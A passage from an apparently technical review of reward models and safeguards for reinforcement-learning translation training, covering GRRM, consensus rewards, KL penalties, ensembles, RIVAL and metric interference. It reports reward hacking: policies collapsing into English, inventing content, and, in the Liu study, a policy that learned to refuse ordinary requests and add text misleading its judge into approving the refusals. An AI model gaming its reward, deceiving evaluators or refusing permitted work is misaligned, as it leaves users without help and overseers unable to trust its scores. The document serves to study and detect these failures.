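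A tied score counts as an error here, as in WMT's 2025 segment-level test, although it does less harm in training than a reversed order. Joint ranking fixed a tie in the restaurant example. It also fixed a reversal in another case, in which Gemini had scored a translation with invented content above an accurate but stiff one.

### How GRRM learns to rank

Running Gemini inside a training loop would be slow and expensive, so GRRM (Group Relative Reward Model) uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to judge translations instead. It reads the source and up to four candidate translations, writes a comparison of the candidates, ranks them, and then scores each one.

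The training data covers about 18,800 Chinese and English source texts with two to four translations each. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked and scored the translations together. After SFT on these labels, the team trained GRRM with reinforcement learning, using the reward

$$R = C\,(R_{\text{rank}} + R_{\text{score}})$$

$C$ is 1 if the written ranking matches the order of the scores and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{rank}}$ is the share of pairs that GRRM orders the same way as Gemini. $R_{\text{score}}$ is the average over pairs of a value that depends on the gap between the two scores, which is 1 if GRRM's gap equals Gemini's, 0.6 if it differs by one point, 0.2 if it differs by two and 0 otherwise.

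Suppose Gemini scores three translations 9, 6 and 6, and GRRM scores them 8, 6 and 5. GRRM orders two of the three pairs correctly but gives the tied pair different scores, so $R_{\text{rank}}$ is 0.67. The gaps between GRRM's scores are 2, 3 and 1, while Gemini's are 3, 3 and 0. The rewards for these gaps are 0.6, 1 and 0.6, which average 0.73. If the written ranking matches the scores, the total reward is 1.4.

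### A collapse that tests into English would hide

The GRRM team then compared several rewards in translation training. The policy was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which had first gone through SFT on Chinese and English examples with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning covered ten languages and used four candidates per source. For the comparison, the judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that was not used as a reward. It scored the translations out of 100 with human references at hand. "Other languages" means German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese and Russian:

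| Reward | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | English–other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 |
| CometKiwi | 88.78 | 84.50 | 75.40 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 |
| Trained single-output judge | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 |

With the single-output judge as the reward, the score for the seven other languages fell from 65.71 to 8.15 because the policy tended to answer in English. The judge's rewards had approached their maximum early in training, so training looked successful from the reward curve. The same thing happened with a policy that wrote no reasoning, whose score fell from 75.33 to 7.13.

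The Chinese-to-English column shows no sign of this. English is the correct language there, so a policy that always writes English is not penalized, and the single-output judge looks like the second-best reward in the table. On BLEURT it beats GRRM, by 68.63 to 67.41. A developer who tests a multilingual model only on translation into English could therefore choose the worst of these rewards. The test has to include several target languages, and at least some of them should differ from the language that dominates the model's training data.

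Seeing the candidates together helps the judge notice a translation in the wrong language when another is in the right one. But if all four candidates are in English, a ranking can't penalise the error. A separate language check works in either case. The experiment did not include a single-output judge with such a check, so it is unclear how much of GRRM's advantage would remain over such a judge.

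In this table, BLEURT as a reward came within two points of GRRM for the seven other languages, and a BLEURT score takes far less computation than a written comparison. But BLEURT needs reference translations, and GRRM led it by 2.5 to 4 points on the challenge set.

GPT-5.6 Luna also compared the GRRM-trained policy with SeedX-PPO, another 7-billion-parameter translation model, on the challenge set. It preferred the GRRM-trained policy in 56% of cases and SeedX-PPO in 40%. All of these results come from metrics and LLM judges. Because GPT-4o showed the same preference for classical Chinese as DeepSeek-V3, a human evaluation would be more informative than another LLM judge.

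### The limits of ranking a group

A ranking puts some candidate first even if every candidate is bad. GRPO reinforces the best of a bad group under any reward, but with a fixed-scale metric the developer can discard groups in which no translation reaches a minimum score. GRRM's scores are relative to the group, so a translation that scores 9 for one source may be worse than one that scores 6 for another. Yang and colleagues suggest adding an absolute measure of quality in future work.

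GRRM was trained on groups of at most four candidates, and the team warns that its accuracy may fall with much larger groups. To use groups of eight, a developer would have to retrain it or split each group in half, and scores from the two halves would not be comparable.

GRRM also generates its comparison word by word, which is slower than a regression metric's single pass. Its developers believe it takes less compute than judges that write a separate assessment of every candidate.

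Finally, GRRM's standard of quality comes from Gemini. If Gemini's judgments favor a certain style, GRRM will probably learn that bias, and a policy trained on GRRM can amplify it. The human-rated test sets offer some protection, but their translations come from older systems and may not show new stylistic habits.

### Agreement among samples instead of a judge

A policy can also produce its own reward without a judge. Consensus GRPO, which Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, rewards each candidate for its similarity to the rest of its group:

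$$R(y_i) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} u(y_i, y_j)$$

The similarity measure $u$ is BLEURT, with the other candidates used in place of a reference. Suppose candidates A and B have a similarity of 0.8, C has a similarity of 0.3 with each of them, and every candidate has a similarity of 1 with itself. Each candidate's reward is its average similarity, which is 0.70 for A and B and 0.53 for C, so the update moves the policy away from C.

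Consensus GRPO builds on minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates many translations of each source and outputs the one most similar to the others. With 32 candidates, this takes 1,024 comparisons for every text a user submits. Consensus GRPO makes the comparisons during training, so the trained model generates only one output. For summaries, the team estimates that the computation saved exceeds the computation used for training after roughly 1,300 inputs.

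They compared it with self-rewarding, in which the base model scored the outputs. They also trained with random numbers as the reward, because GRPO sometimes changes a model's scores even when the reward contains no information. The translation column averages COMET over three target languages and two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The summary columns show ROUGE-Lsum, which measures overlap with a human summary of a news article:

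| Method | Translation | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.616 | 0.362 | 0.231 |
| Random reward | 0.638 | 0.329 | 0.226 |
| Self-rewarding | 0.714 | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Minimum Bayes risk decoding | 0.711 | 0.365 | 0.247 |
| Consensus GRPO | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.247 |
| Consensus with Dr. GRPO | 0.748 | 0.416 | 0.232 |

Self-rewarding and Consensus GRPO perform almost equally well in translation. Using Dr. GRPO with consensus improves the result further, but the comparison has no self-rewarding run with Dr. GRPO, so it doesn't show that consensus is the better signal.

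Self-rewarding is much more fragile, however. When the team switched to another published judge prompt, its average translation score fell from 0.707 to 0.465, well below the untrained models. In summarisation, self-rewarding lowered Llama's score from 0.362 to 0.254, which is worse than training on random numbers. Mistral's drop of 0.009 is within the variation between runs. ROUGE-Lsum can give low scores to good summaries that are worded differently from the reference, and there was no human evaluation, but a change of style is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Llama's.

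Consensus also has a weakness. The reward ignores the source text, so a policy that wrote the same unrelated text for every source would get nearly perfect agreement. This collapse did not occur in the experiments, probably because the policies already produced reasonable translations at the start. But if most candidates share a mistake, a candidate that avoids it earns less. The method lowered summary scores for the two smallest Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It looks safest for policies whose typical output is already good and whose candidates tend to make different mistakes.

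### Judges that reason before scoring

More capable judges might seem the natural answer to these problems. Liu and colleagues tested this on general user requests, with gpt-oss-120b in place of human raters. They trained smaller judges on its scores, used each small judge as the reward for three policies, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

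| Small judge | Agreement | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.34 | High |

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges of any size eventually earned nearly perfect rewards, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request improved the judge's agreement, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

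Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of these outcomes. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, yet training with the smaller judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored far higher. A ranking of evaluators like WMT's may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a reward.

The high scores were also misleading. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent justifications, and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. Changing gpt-oss-120b's prompt to target this behaviour did not stop the deception. The same policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark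 on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers.

So the policy had found a weakness that two strong judges shared, though it had trained against neither. Copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have made that weakness easier to find, since a closer imitation probably shares more of the original's weaknesses.

A translation policy has fewer ways to deceive a judge like this, because a length limit would reject most added text and a refusal has little in common with the source. But any LLM judge reads the policy's output as part of its own prompt, so the output can influence the judge in ways it can't influence chrF. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. The study used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge.

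### Planting a known flaw

Nobody knows all of an ordinary judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. An answer that scores 0.6 on the rubric and has the feature earns 1.1, more than a better answer that scores 0.9 without it. The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the two diverge.

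The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was trained on instruction following and health questions, with a separate run for each of four planted preferences on each task. The policy exploited the preference in six of the eight runs. The features preferred in the other two may have been too rare in those tasks for the policy to find.

The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Above 1, it was more common in successful ones. The last column is the final model's score on a benchmark for the task:

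| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
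| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Policies tended to pick up a feature early if it already correlated with good answers, presumably because training reinforced both together. For translation, this suggests monitoring features that good outputs often share, such as fluent, idiomatic phrasing. However, self-praise appeared last on both tasks and did the most damage, so a short trial run could miss the worst flaw.

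Arena-Hard, an LLM-judged benchmark, did not reliably show the harm. The self-praising instruction model scored 10.5 on it, while the model trained without a planted preference scored 8.5.

Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent that searches training logs for exploitation. It receives the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a feature the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature occurs and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when the exploitation began to spread were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Since the policy was exploiting the judge in all six runs, these figures don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

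## Limiting how far training exploits the evaluator

A length limit or a language check only guards against evaluator flaws that the developer already knows about. Other safeguards limit the damage from unknown flaws by restricting how far the policy moves from its starting point, combining several evaluators, or retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest output.

### How true quality rises and falls

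Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can train against an imperfect reward model before the policy gets worse. Human ratings of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They fitted smaller reward models to the gold model's preferences, trained policies against these smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

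They expressed a policy's distance from its starting model as KL divergence, measured in nats. If a policy's typical output has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is about 3 nats, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold reward under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

A larger $a$ means more improvement from training, and a larger $b$ means that over-optimisation sets in sooner. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the formula gives:

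| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | True reward, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The peak is fairly flat, so stopping anywhere between $d = 2$ and $d = 4$ keeps at least 90% of the maximum gain. Beyond $d = 7.39$, the policy is worse than before training. The reward used in training kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so the developer would not see the peak in it.

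The gain falls to zero at 2.72 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks at step 300 would lose its whole gain by about step 800.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ but almost the same $a$. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Choosing the best of $n$ samples followed a different curve, $d(a - bd)$, and needed much less KL for the same improvement. A distance that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for the other.

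Later work supports parts of this law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for output length did not remove the over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

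$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit. Doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats of useful distance.

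They tested the dependence on $M$ with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for $M$, so the exact form is uncertain. They did not train any policies, so the evidence for the rise and fall in reinforcement learning still comes mainly from Gao and colleagues. None of these experiments involved translation, so developers using MetricX or COMET have to find the peak for themselves.

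### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty applies whether or not a move away from the starting model improves the translations. In the best-policy formula behind DPO, a reward advantage of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of an output by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL weight. Suppose a type of flawed output starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and earns 0.05 more reward than sound translations:

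| KL weight | Factor by which the odds rise | Final share of flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.001 | More than a billion billion | Practically 100% |

A real improvement would spread as far as a flaw that had the same starting odds and earned the same extra reward. The penalty can therefore suppress flaws that are rare at the start and earn little extra reward, but it also suppresses good translations that are equally rare and earn no more reward.

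A KL penalty does little to stop training from amplifying a flaw that the starting model already has. When LLaMAX was trained on MetricX alone, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92%. If the starting model were equally likely to use the wrong language for every source text, always using the wrong language would add only 2.6 nats of KL divergence. At the KL weight of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used, the resulting penalty is 0.026, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1.

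In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as early stopping because it made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given distance from that point, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the imperfect reward model but no higher on the gold model, which represented true reward. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

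The translation studies compared earlier used KL weights from 0 to 0.04. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001. These weights are hard to compare because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the advantage of 0.05 in the example becomes 2.5, and a KL weight of 0.05 restrains the policy no more than a weight of 0.001 does in the table. Even so, short runs may end long before the flaw has spread that far.

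Setting the penalty's weight to zero removes the need to run the starting model during training. Feng and colleagues found that without the penalty, responses first became shorter and then grew longer. However, translation quality had improved substantially before step 400, when responses were not yet much longer, so the penalty did not seem necessary for the gains.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation models for 1,600 languages, uses the DAPO algorithm but restores the KL penalty, which DAPO omits, to keep the policy near its SFT checkpoint. The reward averaged chrF++ and BLEU. Reinforcement learning changed the xCOMET averages by only −0.001 to +0.012, so the policy avoided exploiting the reward partly because it changed little.

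### When to stop training

Early stopping means going back to the checkpoint with the highest true quality, which has to be judged by something other than the reward. Han and colleagues checked their policies every 50 steps on held-out sentences, but scored the translations with the training reward. This kind of check can show whether a policy has merely memorised its training sentences, but not whether it is exploiting the evaluator, because the evaluator has the same flaws on new sentences.

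More useful signals include chrF on a few hundred texts with trusted references, an evaluator unrelated to the reward, and human ratings of a small sample. A drop in any of these while the reward rises suggests over-optimisation, but a single small drop is weak evidence. For example, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspected reward hacking in Yoruba because their larger model's COMET-22 score fell by 0.006. However, its chrF++ score rose slightly, and both changes could be noise.

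A workable rule is to translate the same 300 texts every 50 steps, stop after three consecutive falls in the independent score, and restore the best checkpoint. In a run of 1,000 steps, this requires 6,000 extra scores, about 1% of the 512,000 that the earlier example run needs for training. Waiting for three falls should reduce quality only slightly, since the score's peak is usually fairly flat. A sudden rise in wrong-language or overlong outputs justifies stopping at once.

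A pilot run with a smaller policy may also help locate the peak. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence under the same reward model. They tried only these two sizes, so a developer should treat the pilot's peak as a point to check more often.

### Ensembles and shared blind spots

An ensemble scores each output with several evaluators and combines the results, usually by averaging them. Some ensembles instead use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the evaluators disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early study of ensembles as a defence.

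These invented scores for three evaluators show when an ensemble helps:

| Translation | A | B | C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Padded with invented content | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Accurate, but in the wrong language | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Only evaluator A overrates the padded translation, so the average puts it below the correct one. All three overrate the translation in the wrong language, which then ranks first on both the average and the lowest score. Penalizing disagreement would not help much, because their scores for it are nearly the same.

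Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit with a standard formula. If each of $J$ evaluators has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging four evaluators with independent errors reduces the error variance to 25% of a single evaluator's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging four reduces it only to 70%, and averaging a hundred only to 60%, which is still higher than the 50% from two independent evaluators.

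They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every evaluator gives a translation 0.9, its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.5 with every evaluator 0.4 too high. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a reference or a human rating. The correlation between two evaluators' scores is not enough, because it reflects both agreement about real quality and shared mistakes. For example, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between LaBSE and COMETKiwi across 5,060 translations, which shows that the two are not redundant but not whether they share mistakes.

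Afrin and Shihab summarise a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning on preferences than when they differed only in the fine-tuning. Some flawed outputs still received high scores from every member.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Using several models as evaluators made the reward curve smoother. But the share of correct answers still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as happened when the policy evaluated itself.

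Averaging scores from several evaluators reduces the effect of errors they do not share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a substitute reward carry over to the true one if the two are close enough, and uses this to explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking. Because the main learned metrics for translation are trained on WMT ratings, adding chrF or an LLM judge to an ensemble probably makes its members' errors more independent than adding another of these metrics would.

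Running several large evaluators takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as one shared network with several output layers, a small set of added weights for each ensemble member, or a single model that averages the weights of several reward models. In one comparison it cites, ensembles with added weights resisted reward hacking better than those with separate output layers. All these designs start from similar networks, which makes shared flaws more likely.

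### RIVAL and the invented subtitles

A policy can also drift towards outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *RIVAL* when they trained a model at the video platform Bilibili to translate informal Chinese subtitles into English.

They first tried ordinary RLHF, with GPT-4o's translations in place of human preferences. They split Chinese text produced by speech recognition into groups of ten sentences. GPT-4o wrote a "strong" translation of each group, and Qwen2.5-7B, the policy before training, wrote a "weak" one. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to score the strong translation higher, which it did in 99.5% of pairs.

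Training the policy with GRPO against this reward model raised the reward steadily, and the length of the translations looked normal. But the policy began to invent content not in the source, and it did worse than a model trained by SFT on the same texts. GPT-4o's scores showed the policy catching up with the strong translations at first and then falling behind again.

Li and colleagues blame the reward model's training data, in which every weak translation came from the untrained policy. The reward model may have achieved its high accuracy by learning to recognise the styles of two particular translators, so that accuracy was a poor guide to how it would score a new kind of mistake.

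Their remedy is to retrain the reward model and the policy in turn:

1. The current policy translates the source texts, and the team pairs each result with the strong translation, leaving out pairs that are too similar.
2. The reward model trains on these pairs and on some from earlier rounds, while the policy stays fixed.
3. The policy trains against the new reward model with GRPO, using 16 candidates per source.
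4. The next round starts with the updated policy.

With $\hat{y}$ as the policy's translation and $y^s$ as the strong one, the two models have opposite goals:

$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\theta}\ \ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, \hat{y})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y^s)\right]$$

Suppose the reward model gives a strong translation 3 points and the policy's translation 1 point. The policy then learns to raise its score to 2.8 by adding invented remarks. In the next round, these padded translations become the weak examples, and the reward model learns to score them lower.

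GPT-4o graded the subtitles from 1 to 4. The first round is in effect ordinary RLHF:

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.52 | 3.40 | 64.03 |
| SFT | 2.97 | 3.74 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 2.69 | 3.40 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.28 | 3.86 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, round 3 | 3.06 | 3.82 | 66.49 |

The second round overtook SFT, which suggests that renewing the reward model helped. In the third, GPT-4o's scores fell while COMETKiwi still rose slightly.

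These scores do not show whether RIVAL stopped the policy from inventing content. GPT-4o was instructed not to deduct accuracy points for logically plausible additions, and the completeness score covers only omissions. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the policy learned to match. Three human annotators gave scores similar to GPT-4o's, but counting invented passages would have tested this more directly.

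For a second experiment, on WMT texts, the team added another output to the reward model, which predicts a translation's BLEU score without seeing the reference. This was meant to keep the policy from wandering. German was not part of the training:

| Model | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese COMETKiwi | English–German BLEU | English–German COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | 27.23 | 71.53 |
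| SFT | 38.77 | 71.39 | 22.16 | 67.88 |
| Preferences only, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 23.96 | 69.81 |
| Preferences and BLEU, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 26.44 | 71.50 |
| Preferences and BLEU, round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 25.70 | 69.93 |
| Preferences and BLEU, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 25.25 | 68.74 |

With predicted BLEU in the reward, both Chinese scores rose in every round and ended above SFT. German translation got worse in every round, though less than under SFT. The team used no KL penalty, but their learning rate was 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the one Han and colleagues chose. A low learning rate, like a KL penalty, limits how far the policy moves.

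The law of Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the gain from renewing the reward model. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, the extra gain is $b\,d \log k$. With $b = 0.5$ and $d = 2.72$, four rounds would add 1.88 to the peak of 1.36. This optimistically assumes that every round is as productive as the first. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank with each round but improvements began to level off after the third. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it left less room for improvement. RIVAL continues from the latest policy, so restarting from the original one might reduce the damage to German.

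### MiLMMT-46 and weight interpolation

Xiaomi's MiLMMT-46-v1.0 combines several of these safeguards. Han and colleagues started from SFT models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters that translate between 46 languages. The reward is the average of the xCOMET and COMETKiwi scores, both computed without reference translations, but it is zero if a language identifier detects that the output is in the wrong language.

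Before training, they sampled eight translations for each of about 264,000 source texts. They kept the 12% of texts whose average reward lay between 0.30 and 0.95 and whose rewards had a standard deviation of at least 0.05. The filter helps keep GRPO from turning trivial score differences into large updates, but it required generating about 2.1 million translations, nearly three times as many as the training itself.

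After reinforcement learning, they mixed the weights of the trained model with those of the SFT model:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{RL}}$$

They chose $\alpha = 0.5$, so a weight of 0.20 in the SFT model and 0.26 in the trained one becomes 0.23. Averaged over the three sizes, their figures imply these changes from the SFT models on FLORES+, a multilingual test set with references:

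| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET with reference |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | −4.8 | +1.7 |
| Halfway mixture | −1.2 | +1.2 |

The mixture recovers about three quarters of the lost spBLEU and keeps about two thirds of the xCOMET gain. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, both fractions would be half, so mixing does better on both measures. Raising $\alpha$ further helped less, and for the largest model, an increase from 0.7 to 0.9 raised spBLEU by 0.37 points but lowered xCOMET by 0.39 points.

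It is less certain that the mixture translates better. Han and colleagues consider the fall in spBLEU less informative than the gains in learned metrics, but xCOMET and COMETKiwi provided the reward and are also the main measures of success. Without human ratings, the gains may partly reflect flaws that both evaluators share. Interpolation can't separate the effects of these flaws from real improvements, because it shrinks the whole change made by training.

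The team also trained the 1- and 4-billion-parameter models, on their own outputs and without an evaluator, to imitate the finished 12-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model came within 0.1 xCOMET points of the version trained by reinforcement learning and mixed with SFT. This method avoids running the evaluators for every model size, but the smaller models can inherit any exploits the large one has learned.

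### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Extra computation | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | One pass through the starting model per output, plus memory for that model | Slows real improvements too |
| Early stopping | About 1% more scoring in the example above | Trusted references or raters' time |
| Ensemble of separate evaluators | Scoring cost grows with each evaluator; Xiaomi ran two with about 10 billion parameters each | Effort to find evaluators with different flaws |
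| Ensemble on a shared network | Little more than one evaluator | Members are more likely to share flaws |
| Retraining the reward model | In RIVAL, 64 processors for the reward model and 8 GPUs for the policy | New strong translations or human preferences |
| Weight interpolation | No training, only tests of a few mixtures | Gives up part of the gain |

The KL penalty takes less memory when a developer trains only a small set of added weights. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues switched off the added weights to recover the starting model, so they didn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

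Early stopping and interpolation are worth trying first because they need little more than saved checkpoints and an independent test. Retraining the reward model makes sense when someone reading the outputs finds a new kind of mistake that it rewards, and better translations of the same texts can be supplied.

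## Checking whether the translations improved

A developer who has trained a policy on MetricX can't use MetricX to decide whether to release the policy, and switching to a related metric only partly solves this problem. The clearest measurements of how much of the problem remains come from experiments that used metrics to select translations and training data, without reinforcement learning.

### Selecting translations with a metric

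Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the method behind Consensus GRPO, scores each candidate translation using the other candidates as references and outputs the one with the highest average score. It does not change the model's parameters.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, used MBR decoding to study metric interference. Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 20 Chinese candidates for each English text in WMT's 2023 test set, and one metric at a time chose among them. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Only MetricX is better when lower:

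| Output chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Choosing outputs by their COMET scores raised COMET by more than a point and lowered chrF by 3.5. Earlier work on score differences suggests that when two systems differ this much in COMET, people would prefer the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high here, because COMET was used both to choose the outputs and to score them. Some of the gain is probably real, since human raters in several earlier studies preferred MBR decoding to greedy decoding, but the scores don't show how much.

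LLM judges have the same problem. For Chinese to English, the team also used Prometheus 2, an open-weight judge with 7 billion parameters, to choose outputs. The average Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Interference was milder when metrics selected training data. The team trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three QE metrics. Most metrics, including the lexical ones, gave higher scores to the models trained on filtered data than to the one trained on random data. But CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each scored the model trained on its own selection highest, so their scores don't show which filter was best.

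Pombal and colleagues leave training on metric preferences to future work, so applying their results to reinforcement learning is an inference. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, as data filtering does, but it also favours the highest-scoring of the model's own outputs, as MBR decoding does. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on COMETKiwi lost about 8 BLEU points on English-to-Chinese translation, and this drop looks more like the MBR result.

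### Why a second metric is weak protection

Averages hide much of the distortion, so Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 segment by segment. When they switched to the 70-billion-parameter version, a change that does not involve COMET, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction in more than 70% of segments. When they kept the small model and chose its outputs with COMET, the two metrics agreed in about 63% of segments, and in roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Segments with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

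Choosing outputs with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly but less strongly, even though COMET was not used to choose them. BLEURT and COMET are built on different networks, but they were trained on similar human ratings, and their scores for individual segments correlate at 0.75. In the table, BLEURT-based selection lowered chrF by 4.3 points and COMET by only 0.16, while CometKiwi and MetricX scores improved.

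Suppose training raises the reward by 5 points. Of these, 2 come from better translations, 2 from a flaw that the reward shares with a second metric, and 1 from a flaw that only the reward has. The second metric rises by 4 points, so it seems to confirm 80% of the gain, although only 40% comes from better translations.

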